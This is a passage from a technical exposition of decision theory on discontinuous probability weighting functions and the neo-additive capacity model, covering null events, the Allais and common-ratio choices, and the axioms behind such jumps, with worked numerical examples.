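For example, let three horses A, B and C have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and let W(E) = 0.07 + 0.77P(E) for every event that is neither impossible nor certain. Then W(A) = 0.224, W(B) = 0.301 and W(A or B) = 0.455, which is 0.07 less than the sum of the first two. The shortfall is 0.07 for every pair of horses, however likely they are. Adding A to "B or C" produces certainty and raises W by 0.314, while adding A to B alone raises it by 0.154. The difference is 0.16, and it would be the same if B or C were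 the horse added.

### Null events and events of probability zero

With infinitely many states, one also has to decide which events count as impossible, because an event with probability zero can still happen. Under a uniform distribution on [0, 1], each single number has probability zero, yet one of them will come up. Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant (2003), in *Choice under Uncertainty with the Best and Worst in Mind*, call an event *null* if its capacity is zero, so that a bet on it is worth nothing, and *universal* if its capacity is one. They choose a largest null event Z whose complement is universal. Their capacity is linear in a probability measure except for a jump at each end. It jumps at every event not contained in Z, even if the event has probability zero.

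In their example, a decision maker considers the numbers below 0.5 impossible and has a uniform distribution over the numbers from 0.5 to 1. Both 0.3 and 0.7 have probability zero, but the capacity of 0.3 is 0 and the capacity of 0.7 is λ. If λ is 0.07, a bet that pays 1,000 dollars on exactly 0.7 is worth 70 dollars, while the same bet on exactly 0.3 is worth nothing. The number 0.7 matters only when it brings the best or the worst outcome. If a bet pays 1,000 dollars above 0.9 and 200 dollars otherwise, paying 500 instead of 200 at exactly 0.7 does not change its value.

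Leonard Savage's older definition is stricter, because under it an event is null only if changing any act's outcomes on that event makes no difference. The two definitions differ when λ = 0 and γ = 0.16. A bet on exactly 0.7 is then worth nothing, so the event is null in the weaker sense. But an act that pays 1,000 dollars except at exactly 0.7, where it pays nothing, is worth only 840 dollars, so the event is not null in Savage's sense. Eichberger, Grant and Lefort (2009), in *Neo-additive capacities and updating*, exclude such cases by assuming that the complement of a null event is universal. Their generalised model still permits an event to have positive probability and zero capacity. A person with such a capacity ignores the event when it alone brings the best outcome, which Eichberger, Grant and Lefort interpret as a form of pessimism.

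A capacity can jump where no weighting function does. If W(E) = w(P(E)), every event of probability zero has the capacity w(0) = 0, so no w can give the event 0.3 a capacity of 0 and the event 0.7 a capacity of 0.07. A person who pays for the bet on 0.7 also violates stochastic dominance, since the bet is the same lottery as receiving nothing for certain.

The upper jump is largest when the weighting function is 0 at every probability below one and 1 at one. This function gives all the weight to the worst outcome after disregarding events of probability zero. *Rating criteria, risk measures, and risk consistency* (2025) uses it and identifies the resulting value as the *essential infimum*. For the act that pays 1,000 dollars except at exactly 0.7, that value is 1,000. By contrast, a capacity that is 1 for the certain event and 0 for every other event values the same act at 0.

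Turning the jump of the capacity into a jump of w requires counting all events of probability zero as null. On an interval, a single largest null event cannot cover them all, because each point has probability zero and the points together make up the whole interval. A collection of null events can be used instead. Eichberger and colleagues require the collection to include the impossible event, every part of a null event and the union of any two null events, but to exclude the certain event. Their set of states is finite, but the events of probability zero on [0, 1] meet the same conditions. Webb (2015), in *Piecewise Additivity for Nonexpected Utility*, takes this approach when extending the model to infinitely many states. The capacity is 0 at probability zero, 1 at probability one and linear in between, so it has the form w(P(E)) and its jumps are those of w.

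In one more exception, the probability measure itself causes the jump. For example, a "random whole number" can be defined so that every single number has probability zero and every event "at least n" has probability one. Such a measure is additive for finitely many events but not for infinitely many. As n grows, the events "at least n" shrink to the impossible event while their probability stays at one, so the capacity jumps even if w is the diagonal. Chateauneuf and colleagues allow such measures, whereas Van Oosten and Wang require additivity over infinite sequences of events. If the measure meets that requirement and there are events of every probability, W(E) = w(P(E)) jumps at an end exactly when w does.

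### Kahneman and Tversky's remarks in 1979

In their 1979 article, Kahneman and Tversky drew a weighting function that stops short of both corners of the graph. al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2010), in *Probability Weighting Functions*, reproduce the drawing and the accompanying passage, and read the function as discontinuous at both ends. Kahneman and Tversky wrote more cautiously of "apparent discontinuities". They suggested that there may be a lower limit to the weight a person can attach to an event, if it gets any weight at all, and that a similar "quantum of doubt" might keep the weight of any uncertain event some way below one.

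Kahneman and Tversky then described a tendency with the opposite effect, in which people who simplify a choice may discard extremely unlikely events and treat extremely likely ones as certain. They concluded that "highly unlikely events are either ignored or overweighted" and that the weighting function is not well behaved near zero and one.

These two tendencies require different functions. If someone ignores all probabilities below 0.1%, the weight stays at zero up to that threshold and jumps there, not at zero. A one-in-a-million chance of 2,000 dollars is worth nothing to this person, but it is worth 140 dollars to someone whose weighting function has a jump of 0.07 at zero. The 1979 passage can be right about both tendencies if they occur in different people, or in the same person on different occasions, but it does not imply a jump at zero.

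### Jumps, infinite slopes and kinks

Prelec's function has infinite slope at both ends, and near zero it shares a property with a jump. If two probabilities shrink toward zero while their ratio stays fixed, the ratio of their weights approaches 1, so for very small chances the size of the prize eventually matters more than the odds. Prelec notes that this does not hold near one. With exponent 0.65, doubling a tiny risk of missing a nearly certain prize multiplies the weight of that risk by about 1.57, whereas with a jump at one the weight would hardly change.

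A function can also have a jump and bend smoothly elsewhere. If compound invariance, the axiom behind Prelec's formula, holds only for probabilities strictly between zero and one, the formula acquires a constant factor below one, and w can jump at certainty. A different axiom produces a jump at zero. It requires common-ratio violations to persist when every prize also depends on some further independent event. One of the functions that satisfy it is

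w(p) = exp(−(β/α)(1 − p^α)),

which, for positive α and β, approaches exp(−β/α) instead of zero as p falls. With β/α = 2.66 the lower jump is 0.07.

Webb's alternative replaces each jump with a short, steep straight line. For some small probability k,

- w(p) = (s + λ/k)p for p up to k
- w(p) = λ + sp for p from k to 1 − k
- w(p) = 1 − (s + γ/k)(1 − p) for p from 1 − k upwards.

This function is continuous, with kinks at k and 1 − k. Here λ and γ are the gaps that the middle line would leave at zero and one if it were extended, not jumps in the function. The table compares the three types of function, using k = 1% for Webb's. The rows for worst outcomes show 1 − w(1 − p).

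| Outcome | Its probability | Jumps (λ = 0.07, s = 0.77) | Prelec (exponent 0.65) | Webb (k = 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 0.109 | 0.130 | 0.109 |
| Best | 1% | 0.078 | 0.067 | 0.078 |
| Best | one in a million | 0.070 | 0.0040 | 0.000008 |
| Worst | 5% | 0.199 | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| Worst | 1% | 0.168 | 0.049 | 0.168 |
| Worst | one in a million | 0.160 | 0.00013 | 0.000017 |

For a best outcome, the jump function and Prelec's give nearly the same weight to a probability of 1%, but at one in a million the jump function's weight is about seventeen times Prelec's. With linear utility, a one-in-a-million chance of a million dollars would be worth $70,000 under the jump function, about $4,000 under Prelec's and about $8 under Webb's. For a worst outcome, the jump function's weight at one in a million is more than a thousand times Prelec's.

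The probabilities in everyday examples of the certainty effect are not small enough to separate these functions. In an example that al-Nowaihi and Dhami repeat from the 1979 article, a person forced to play Russian roulette would pay more to remove the only bullet than to reduce the number of bullets from four to three. Removing the only bullet raises the chance of survival from 5/6 to 1, which adds a weight of 0.29 with the jumps and 0.28 with Prelec's curve. Going from four bullets to three adds 0.13 and 0.11 respectively, so both functions account for the example about equally well.

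*Piecewise Linear Rank-Dependent Utility* (Webb, 2016) explains that no finite set of measurements can prove that w jumps. Suppose an experimenter measures w at several probabilities and finds that all the points lie on a straight line that misses (0, 0) and (1, 1). A continuous function can pass through the same points if it is steep below the lowest probability tested and above the highest. But because w is increasing, the jump at zero cannot be larger than the weight of the lowest probability tested, and a continuous function must fit its whole initial rise below that probability. Data can also count against a particular curve, such as Prelec's with exponent 0.65.

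Even if no experiment could tell a jump from a kink, the difference can decide whether a best choice exists. Webb considers a person who can choose the probability q of being fully insured, for instance by deliberate randomisation. Suppose she has 100 dollars, has a 95% chance of losing all of it, and can insure it at the fair price of 95 dollars. Let her utility be the square root of money and her weighting function the one with λ = 0.07 and s = 0.77. Her position is as good as a sure 5.80 dollars at q = 0.99 and 5.86 dollars at q = 0.999. At q = 1 she has exactly 5 dollars, because she no longer has any chance of keeping the whole 100, and that chance had carried a weight of 0.07. She therefore always wants q to be closer to one but never equal to it, so no q is best. If she can choose only from a finite list, she takes the highest q below one. With Webb's continuous function and k = 0.1%,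 she has a best choice, q = 0.98, even when every q is available.

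## The neo-additive model: a straight line with two jumps

The simplest weighting function that jumps at both ends has w(0) = 0, w(1) = 1 and w(p) = λ + sp in between. It follows proposals by David Bell in 1985 and Michèle Cohen in 1992 to give extra weight to the best and worst outcomes of a lottery and keep expected utility for everything else. Chateauneuf and colleagues extended the idea to events without stated probabilities and called the resulting capacity *neo-additive*, short for "non-extreme-outcome-additive".

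### A mixture of three capacities

A neo-additive capacity is a weighted average of a probability measure π and two extreme capacities. One of these, μ₀, is 1 for the certain event and 0 for every other event. It represents complete pessimism, because a person with this capacity would pay nothing for a bet that could possibly lose. The other, μ₁, is 0 for the impossible event and 1 for every other event. It represents complete optimism, because any bet that could possibly win is worth as much as the prize. (Null events count as impossible, and their complements as certain.) With non-negative γ and λ that sum to at most one, and s = 1 − γ − λ,

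W(E) = γμ₀(E) + λμ₁(E) + sπ(E).

If E is neither impossible nor certain, μ₀(E) is 0 and μ₁(E) is 1, which leaves W(E) = λ + sπ(E).

The value of an act follows from the way Choquet expected utility forms its weights. Each decision weight is a difference between two values of the capacity. If the capacity is a mixture, the weights are therefore the same mixture, and so is the value of the act. Under μ₀, the capacity of "this outcome or better" stays at 0 until the worst outcome is included, so the worst outcome gets all the weight. Under μ₁, it is 1 as soon as the best outcome is included, so the best outcome gets all the weight. Under π the value is ordinary expected utility. Together,

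value = γ × u(worst outcome) + λ × u(best outcome) + s × expected utility.

For a lottery with known probabilities, the best outcome has weight λ + sp₁, the worst has γ + spₙ, and each outcome in between has spⱼ. The person acts like an expected-utility maximiser who expects to receive the worst outcome outright with probability γ, the best outright with probability λ, and otherwise to play the lottery as described.

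Take a lottery that pays 100 dollars with probability 10%, 50 dollars with 80% and nothing with 10%, and let λ = 0.07, γ = 0.16 and s = 0.77:

| Outcome | Probability | Decision weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.07 + 0.077 = 0.147 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.616 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.16 + 0.077 = 0.237 |

With linear utility, the lottery is worth 14.70 + 30.80 = 45.50 dollars. The value formula gives the same sum as 0.07 × 100 + 0.77 × 50, where 50 is the expected value, and does not require ranking the middle outcomes.

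This simplicity is the model's main attraction for applied work. Webb and Zank (2011) point out in *Accounting for Optimism and Pessimism in Expected Utility* that if two lotteries have the same best and worst outcomes, the λ and γ terms cancel and the person chooses by expected utility alone. Departures from expected utility can therefore occur only when the lotteries differ in their best or worst outcome. When only the best outcomes differ, the person compares the lotteries by expected utility plus λ/s times the utility of the best outcome. In the example, λ/s is 0.09 and γ/s, the corresponding ratio for worst outcomes, is 0.21.

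Webb and Zank use these ratios to compare people. If two people have the same λ, the one with the larger γ counts as both more optimistic and more pessimistic, because that person's smaller s makes both extremes matter more relative to expected utility.

Notation varies between papers. The symbols γ and λ come from the 2003 working paper by Chateauneuf and colleagues. The version published in 2007 combines the two extreme capacities into a single *Hurwicz capacity*, which distinguishes only between impossible, possible and certain events. A neo-additive capacity is a mixture of a probability and a Hurwicz capacity. The Hurwicz capacity has weight λ + γ in this mixture and assigns the value λ/(λ + γ) to every event that is possible but not certain. Eichberger and colleagues write a + bπ(E) instead, so their a is λ and their b is s.

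### Why two jumps make an inverse S

The form with the Hurwicz capacity makes it easy to see where the function crosses the diagonal. Write c for λ/(λ + γ). For any probability strictly between zero and one,

w(p) = (1 − λ − γ)p + (λ + γ)c, and so w(p) − p = (λ + γ)(c − p).

Every weight is an average of the true probability and the fixed number c. If both jumps are positive, probabilities below c are overweighted and those above c are underweighted, so the function crosses the diagonal from above at c. With λ = 0.07 and γ = 0.16, the crossing point is 0.07/0.23, or about 0.30. Halving both jumps doesn't move the crossing point, but it halves the distance between every weight and the diagonal. The sum of the jumps therefore determines how insensitive the person is to probability, and their ratio determines where overweighting turns into underweighting.

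The crossing point also matters for choices between certain amounts and lotteries. Suppose utility is linear and a person has 50 dollars for certain. Replacing any part of that certainty, say 20 percentage points, with a 10% chance of 100 dollars and a 10% chance of nothing leaves the expected value at 50 dollars. But the new lottery is worth 0.07 × 100 + 0.77 × 50 = 45.50 dollars to the person, who refuses it. Suppose instead that the person has 20 dollars for certain. Replacing 20 percentage points of that certainty with a 4% chance of 100 dollars and a 16% chance of nothing gives a lottery worth 0.07 × 100 + 0.77 × 20 = 22.40 dollars, which the person accepts.

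In general, a sure amount m is better than such a lottery with top prize M if m > λM + sm, or equivalently, if m/M > λ/(λ + γ). The number of percentage points exchanged does not affect this condition, which Chateauneuf and colleagues derive from Wakker's test for optimism and pessimism. The same person can therefore appear optimistic when m/M is below the crossing point and pessimistic when it is above.

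The function is also *cavex*, meaning first concave and then convex, and the change can be placed at any probability b strictly between 0 and 1. A function is concave if the straight line between any two points of its graph never rises above the graph, and convex if the line never falls below it. Between two probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, the line and the graph coincide, so only lines that start at 0 or end at 1 need checking. For 0 < t < 1, the line from (0, 0) to (q, λ + sq) has the height tλ + stq at the probability tq. The graph has the height λ + stq there, which is higher by (1 − t)λ, so the function is concave from 0 to b. The line from (q, λ + sq) to (1, 1) lies above the graph by tγ at a fraction t of the distance from q to 1, so the function is convex from b to 1.

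Because b is arbitrary, the model has no turning point that an experiment could locate. According to Wakker, most experiments find one between 0.20 and 0.35. If the change from concave to convex happens in that range, and not only at the ends, the straight line is an approximation.

The neo-additive weighting function satisfies bounded subadditivity. An increase of q in probability adds sq to the weight between two interior probabilities, λ + sq if it starts at zero, and γ + sq if it ends at one, so it adds at least as much at either end as in the middle. The indices d and d′ therefore equal λ and γ, as they do for any straight line that runs all the way to the ends.

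Lower subadditivity still needs the boundary constant ε whenever γ is greater than λ. Without it, the condition would also have to hold when the comparison step ends at certainty, which requires λ + sq ≥ γ + sq. In the example, two halves have a combined weight of 2 × 0.455 = 0.91, but certainty has a weight of 1. Any positive ε, however small, removes the problem because it excludes the steps that end at one. Upper subadditivity needs no constant if γ is at least as large as λ. A smooth curve can need a larger ε. According to Tversky and Wakker, the log-odds curve that Tversky and Fox fitted is subadditive with ε = 0.07.

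One jump satisfies two of the three definitions, but only in their weak form. If λ = 0 and γ is positive, the function is convex throughout, which counts as cavex, and it is subadditive with a lower index of zero. But it lies below the diagonal between zero and one, so it underweights unlikely best outcomes. If γ = 0 and λ is positive, the function lies above the diagonal. The function overweights both extremes only if it has both jumps.

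### Predicted and observed values

The values 0.07 and 0.16 come from Tversky and Fox's experiments, so one can test them on the certainty equivalents that Tversky and Kahneman collected from different people. The predictions assume linear utility:

| Lottery | Expected value | Predicted value | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of 100 | 5 | 10.85 | 14 |
| 50% chance of 100 | 50 | 45.50 | 36 |
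| 95% chance of 100 | 95 | 80.15 | 78 |
| 10% chance of 50 | 5 | 7.35 | 9 |
| 90% chance of 50 | 45 | 38.15 | 37 |

Every prediction is on the correct side of the expected value. The errors are about $3 or less at the ends of the probability scale, but the prediction for an even chance of $100 is off by $9.50.

Larger jumps improve the fit at the ends but not in the middle. The line through the medians for 5% and 95% has λ = 0.10 and γ = 0.18, and it predicts 8.80 and 37.20 dollars for the two lotteries with a prize of 50, almost exactly what the students said. But any straight line that gives 14 at 5% and 78 at 95% must give 46, the midpoint, at 50%. Concave utility brings the prediction for the even chance closer to the observed median. With square-root utility it falls to 39.50, but matching the other two medians then requires a lower jump of 0.35, about five times Tversky and Fox's estimate.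 These medians suggest that the function dips below a straight line in the middle, as Tversky and Kahneman's curve does.

Losses again need their own weighting function. A single function predicts that a 5% chance of losing 100 dollars is as bad as a sure loss of 19.85 dollars, far more than the observed median of 8. With a separate function for losses, as in cumulative prospect theory, and the same two jumps, the prediction improves to 10.85. For a 95% chance of losing 100 dollars, the single function predicts a sure loss of 89.15 and the separate function predicts 80.15, compared with the observed 84.

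### The Allais choices

In Allais's choices, everything depends on how good a million is compared with 5 million. Set u(0) = 0 and u(5M) = 1, and call u(1M) r. The person prefers the sure million to the lottery with a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of a million and a 1% chance of nothing if

r > λ + s(0.10 + 0.89r).

There is no term with γ on the right because the worst outcome has a utility of zero. Since 1 − 0.89s = λ + γ + 0.11s, the condition becomes

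r > (λ + 0.10s) / (λ + γ + 0.11s).

When no sure million is on offer, the person prefers the 10% chance of 5 million to the 11% chance of a million if λ + 0.10s > (λ + 0.11s)r, or

r < (λ + 0.10s) / (λ + 0.11s).

Allais's pattern occurs for every r between these two bounds. The bounds differ only by the γ in the denominator of the lower one, so if γ = 0 they coincide and no utility function can produce the pattern, however large the lower jump is. The pattern depends on the upper jump because that jump lowers the value of the three lotteries that can pay nothing, all by the same amount, but does not lower the value of the sure million.

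With λ = 0.07 and γ = 0.16, the bounds are 0.467 and 0.950, a wide range. People with linear utility (r = 0.2) or square-root utility (r = 0.447) fall below this range and choose the riskier lottery both times. Cube-root utility gives r = 0.585 and produces the reversal. Under expected utility, both bounds are 10/11, or 0.909. With an upper jump of 0.16 and no lower jump, the bounds are 0.333 and 0.909, so the lower jump does not help explain the pattern and in this case narrows the range.

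The model also predicts that, if γ is not negative, nobody will switch from the safer lottery to the riskier one when the safer one becomes a certainty. But this was the most common switch in Starmer's experiment.

The other prediction is that Allais's pattern should disappear once the safe option is not quite certain. If the sure million becomes a 99% chance of a million, and the riskier lottery's chance of nothing rises from 1% to 2% while its chance of a million falls by the same amount, then all four lotteries can end with nothing. The condition for choosing the safer one is then the same in both choices. More generally, the model predicts that no one will switch when every option carries some risk of the worst outcome. A third of the participants in Camerer's test did switch under such conditions, nearly all of them towards the safer lottery. Some of that may be noise, but noise alone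 is unlikely to favour one direction so strongly.

### Common-ratio choices

In common-ratio choices the two jumps have different effects. Suppose a person can have a smaller prize x with probability p or a larger prize y with half that probability. Under expected utility the person takes the smaller prize if u(x)/u(y) is above one half, whatever p is. In the neo-additive model the ratio must exceed

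- λ + s/2 if the smaller prize is certain
- (λ + sp/2) / (λ + sp) if p is below one.

The table shows how high the ratio must be with both jumps and with each jump alone:

| Probability of the smaller prize | λ = 0.07, γ = 0.16 | Upper jump only (γ = 0.16) | Lower jump only (λ = 0.07) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.455 | 0.420 | 0.535 |
| 0.99 | 0.542 | 0.500 | 0.535 |
| 0.50 | 0.577 | 0.500 | 0.565 |
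| 0.10 | 0.738 | 0.500 | 0.715 |
| 0.01 | 0.950 | 0.500 | 0.941 |

The upper jump favors certainty and has no other effect. Once the smaller prize is less than certain, the threshold rises from 0.42 to 0.50, its value under expected utility, and stays there. With the lower jump, the threshold rises continuously toward one as the probabilities fall. Both chances of winning then have a weight close to λ, so doubling the chance adds almost no value and the larger prize is preferred for its size.

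Suppose the smaller prize gives a person 60% of the utility of the larger one. With both jumps, this person prefers the smaller prize from certainty until its probability falls to 36%, and prefers the larger prize below that. With only the upper jump, they would never switch.

Prelec's example of the common-ratio effect, in which the larger prize is always half as likely as the smaller one, is therefore weak evidence about certainty, because either jump can produce it. The upper jump produces it only for utility ratios between 0.42 and 0.50, while the lower jump produces it for nearly all ratios above 0.535. Reversals among lotteries with no certain prize suggest the lower jump, or a curve that is steep near zero. The original Allais choices depend on how probabilities near one are weighted.

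### Recognising a neo-additive capacity

When events have no stated probabilities, one can still find out whether a capacity is neo-additive, and if so what its jumps are. Chateauneuf and colleagues prove that three conditions are necessary and sufficient, provided that there are at least three mutually exclusive events with capacities strictly between zero and one:

- Adding an event E to an event F raises the capacity by the same amount as adding E to another event G. This applies if E overlaps with neither F nor G, F and G have positive capacity, and neither combination has a capacity of one.
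- For at least one pair of mutually exclusive events whose union has a capacity below one, W(E or F) ≤ W(E) + W(F).
- The dual capacity, 1 minus the capacity of the complement, satisfies the same inequality for at least one such pair.

F and G must have positive capacity, a requirement Eichberger and colleagues state explicitly. If F could be the impossible event, adding E to it would have to raise the capacity by as much as adding E to G does, and the lower jump would be zero.

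The proof builds the probability measure from these increments. Let m(E) be the amount that E adds to the capacity of any event it joins, which is always the same by the first condition. Adding E₁ and E₂ together has the same effect as adding one after the other, so m is additive. If E and F exclude each other and do not exhaust all possibilities, W(E or F) equals both W(F) + m(E) and W(E) + m(F), so W(E) − m(E) = W(F) − m(F). This difference is the same for all such events and equals λ. The increments of a set of mutually exclusive events that covers all possibilities add up to s, and subtracting s and λ from one leaves γ. The second and third conditions ensure that λ and γ are not negative. If s is not zero, dividing m by s gives the probability measure.

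Suppose someone's bets on the three horses from the previous section reveal capacities of 0.224 for A, 0.301 for B, 0.455 for C, 0.455 for "A or B", 0.609 for "A or C" and 0.686 for "B or C". Adding A to either B or C raises the capacity by 0.154. Adding B to either of the others raises it by 0.231, and adding C raises it by 0.385. These increments sum to s = 0.77. Subtracting A's increment from its capacity gives λ = 0.07, so γ = 1 − 0.77 − 0.07 = 0.16. The person's probability for A is 0.154/0.77 = 0.2.

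Most capacities fail this test, including some that treat both extremes in the expected way. For example, suppose three states have capacities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and every pair of states has a capacity of 1/2. Both inequalities hold, but adding the first state to the second raises the capacity by 1/6, while adding it to the third raises it by 1/4, and no probability measure with two jumps can reproduce this difference.

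These conditions describe the capacity. Axioms for the model have to be stated in terms of preferences, from which the capacity is then derived.

### Expected utility, pure attitudes and the Hurwicz criterion

Setting the parameters to particular values gives several older theories:

| Parameters | Theory | Value of an act |
|---|---|---|
| γ = λ = 0 | Expected utility | expected utility |
| λ = 0, γ > 0 | Pure pessimism | γ × u(worst) + (1 − γ) × expected utility |
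| γ = 0, λ > 0 | Pure optimism | λ × u(best) + (1 − λ) × expected utility |
| γ + λ = 1 | Hurwicz criterion | γ × u(worst) + λ × u(best) |

At γ = 1, pure pessimism means choosing the act whose worst outcome is best. The a + bπ(E) form of Eichberger and colleagues also allows cases outside the table, because a can be slightly negative, or a + b slightly above one, as long as every capacity stays between zero and one. If both are true, the person underweights the two extremes and the inverse S becomes an ordinary S.

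The *Hurwicz criterion*, which Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951, uses only the best and worst outcomes and a fixed degree of optimism. It needs no probabilities, which makes it appealing when a decision maker has no idea how likely the events are. With known probabilities it is hard to defend. If the degree of optimism is 0.3 and utility is linear, a 1% chance of 100 dollars and a 99% chance of 100 dollars are both worth 30 dollars. The weighting function is flat between its jumps, so one lottery can stochastically dominate another without being valued more highly. Any positive slope s makes the higher chance preferable. In the neo-additive model with λ = 0.07 and γ = 0.16, the value of an act is 23% the Hurwicz criterion, with a degree of optimism of 0.30, and 77% expected utility.

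## Which axioms allow jumps, and whether a jump can be rational

A person whose neo-additive weighting function jumps at zero or one violates two axioms of expected utility, independence and continuity. Independence, which the Allais choices also violate, requires a preference between two lotteries to stay the same when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportions. Continuity concerns mixing a third lottery R into only one of the two. In the version that Webb and Zank use, if P is better than Q, then P remains better when a small enough chance of R is mixed into P, however bad R is, or into Q, however good R is.

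### A dollar and a minute risk of death

Suppose a person prefers gaining a dollar to gaining nothing. Continuity then requires her to accept the dollar with some positive probability q of dying. Let death have a utility of 0, gaining nothing 1, and gaining a dollar 1.000001. Under expected utility, she accepts if (1 − q) × 1.000001 is more than 1, which holds when q is less than about one in a million. With an upper jump of 0.16, she refuses at every positive q, because any risk of death reduces the weight of survival to less than 0.84 and the dollar is too small to make up for that. The lower jump violates the other half of the axiom, as when a person prefers any chance of 2,000 dollars to a sure 100.

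The upper jump also breaks independence. Let q be one in ten million, and suppose the same person must first undergo an operation that kills half of all patients, so that each option is mixed half and half with death. If she forgoes the dollar, she survives with probability 0.5, which has a weight of 0.455 when λ = 0.07 and s = 0.77. Taking the dollar lowers that weight by about 0.00000004, but raises the utility of survival enough to add 0.00000046 to the option's value. She therefore takes the dollar when she faces the operation and refuses it when she is otherwise safe, although independence requires the same choice in both situations.

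Refusing the dollar at every q does not prove that a person's weighting function jumps. Someone who always minimises the probability of death, and considers money only to break ties, would also refuse it. She would refuse it before the operation too, so she satisfies independence and violates only continuity.

Webb and Zank show that a theory must weaken both continuity and independence to allow jumps, at least if each axiom still holds among lotteries with the same *support*, meaning the same set of possible outcomes. If continuity holds within each support and independence holds everywhere, expected utility follows. In the example, continuity makes some tiny extra risk acceptable before the operation, and independence then removes the operation from the comparison. Expected utility also follows if independence holds only within each support, while continuity and stochastic dominance hold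 everywhere. Any lottery that excludes an outcome is the limit of lotteries that give it a vanishing probability, so continuity extends the expected utility formula from one support to the next.

### Adding the worst outcome, then the best

An early reason for treating extreme outcomes separately came from psychology. Bell observed in *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (1985) that 10,000 dollars may make a person much happier as the top prize in a lottery than as the lowest. People who anticipate disappointment may pay a premium to avoid it, and Bell built this into a theory intended to advise decision makers.

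Disappointment does not have to produce a jump, however. Suppose a lottery pays x with probability p and a smaller amount y otherwise, and a person feels elation or disappointment in proportion to the gap between the result and the expected value. With linear utility, the better prize then has the weight

p + (e − d)p(1 − p),

where e and d are the strengths of elation and disappointment. This is a smooth curve without jumps, because a person feels disappointed only when the bad result occurs, and the expected cost vanishes along with its probability. A jump at certainty needs a cost that she bears even if nothing goes wrong, such as worry.

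In 1988 Itzhak Gilboa and Jean-Yves Jaffray independently made the worst outcome a criterion of its own. Gilboa (1988), in *A Combination of Expected Utility and Maxmin Decision Criteria*, gave axioms for a rule that increases with both the expected utility and the minimum utility of a lottery, and offered it as an explanation of the Allais choices. Jaffray's article, *Choice under risk and the security factor* (1988), weakens independence and continuity to make room for the *security level*, the worst outcome that a lottery can produce. If c₀ is that outcome and c₁, c₂ and so on are the others, Jaffray's value of a lottery is

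v(c₀) + a(c₀) × (p₁[u(c₁) − u(c₀)] + p₂[u(c₂) − u(c₀)] + …).

Setting v = u and a = 1 − γ gives the neo-additive model with an upper jump only. Jaffray's formula is more flexible because a can depend on the worst outcome, c₀. For example, a person might respond fully to probabilities when the worst outcome is a lost umbrella, but much less when it is death.

The axioms are easiest to see in Essid's *Choix dans le risque et effet de certitude* (1997). Independence applies only if the two lotteries being compared have the same security level, and continuity only if the two lotteries being mixed do. Essid also requires stochastic dominance. Before the operation, death is possible with or without the dollar, so independence applies. For the person who is otherwise safe, only one option can end in death, so she can refuse it without violating independence. In the Allais choices, the two options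 have different security levels only in the pair with the sure million, so the axioms permit the usual reversal.

Jaffray's formula covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes, which always have a worst one. Essid extends it to all probability distributions, including those with no limit on losses. Two distributions have the same security level if they guarantee the same amounts. The extension requires utility to be bounded within each group of distributions that share a security level.

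The models of Gilboa and Jaffray add only the worst outcome to expected utility, so they cannot explain why people buy lottery tickets. Michèle Cohen's 1992 model also adds the best outcome. Webb and Zank write the general form as a × expected utility + b, where a and b can depend on the best and worst outcomes but not on their probabilities. The neo-additive model is the special case in which each extreme outcome has a fixed extra weight. Preferences can fit the general form without being neo-additive. In one of Webb and Zank's examples, the worst outcome has an extra weight of 1/6 if it is the worst of all conceivable outcomes, and none otherwise.

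### Bets that share their best and worst events

Chateauneuf and colleagues needed axioms for events without stated probabilities, where one cannot mix lotteries by a draw with known odds, so they mix acts state by state. In each state, an equal mixture of two acts pays an amount whose utility is halfway between the utilities of the original payments. If utility is linear, this is the same as holding half of each bet.

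They find the halfway point from choices alone. Take some event E. The amount z is halfway between x and y if a person is indifferent between these two bets:

- x if E occurs, and y otherwise
- if E occurs, the sure equivalent of "x if E, z otherwise", and if not, the sure equivalent of "z if E, y otherwise"

When one writes out the Choquet values, the capacity of E cancels and u(z) = ½u(x) + ½u(y) remains.

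Their continuity axiom applies only to acts defined on the same finite list of events. For example, if the payment on a horse rises cent by cent, a person's preference cannot reverse in the limit. But the axiom does not cover a prize that depends on smaller and smaller events, and a capacity can jump there.

The key axiom, *extreme events sensitivity*, concerns two equally good acts, f and g, and their mixtures with a third act, h. If all three acts have their best outcomes on a common event and their worst outcomes on a common event, the two mixtures must also be equally good. Schmeidler's axiom for Choquet expected utility requires this only if the acts rank all the states in the same order, so the new axiom is stronger.

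Suppose four equally likely horses, A, B, C and D, run a race, and the bets pay these amounts in dollars:

| Bet | A wins | B wins | C wins | D wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 100 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| g | 100 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| h | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Half f, half h | 100 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Half g, half h | 100 | 40 | 20 | 0 |

The bets f and g are equally good for anyone who regards the horses as equally likely. All three bets are best if A wins and worst if D wins, so the axiom requires indifference between the two mixtures. Schmeidler's axiom does not require this, because g pays more on C than on B while h does the opposite. Someone with Tversky and Kahneman's fitted curve and linear utility would value the last mixture about 18 cents more than the other. The axiom therefore excludes smooth curves, but an experiment could miss a difference this small.

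If the extremes do not coincide, the axiom fixes only the direction of preference. Let λ = 0.07, γ = 0.16 and s = 0.77, with linear utility. A ticket that pays 100 dollars if horse A wins is worth 26.25 dollars, as is the same ticket on horse B. Half of each is worth only 22.75 dollars, because splitting the stake reduces the best outcome to 50 dollars. A ticket that pays 100 dollars unless A wins is worth 64.75 dollars, as is the same ticket on B. Half of each is worth 72.75 dollars, because splitting the stake raises the worst outcome from nothing to 50 dollars. The same person therefore prefers to put her whole stake on one horse to win, but to split it when betting against horses.

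These two axioms characterise the neo-additive model when combined with three more conventional ones (a complete ordering, monotonicity, and independence for bets with two outcomes). The theorem requires at least four mutually exclusive events that matter to the decision maker. With only three, the axioms do not guarantee that an event always adds the same amount to the capacity.

### Consistent jumps with known probabilities

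Webb and Zank work with known probabilities and do not assume that outcomes form a continuum, as amounts of money do, so their axioms also apply to outcomes such as a short list of health states. They keep stochastic dominance, restrict continuity to lotteries with the same support, and replace independence with a condition on shifts of probability. Under this condition, moving the same amount of probability from an outcome to the next better one in two lotteries must not change the preference between them. The condition applies only if the two lotteries have the same best outcome and the same worst outcome, both before and after the shift. In Allais's choices, the sure million and its alternative have different best outcomes and different worst outcomes, so the condition does not rule out the usual pattern of preferences.

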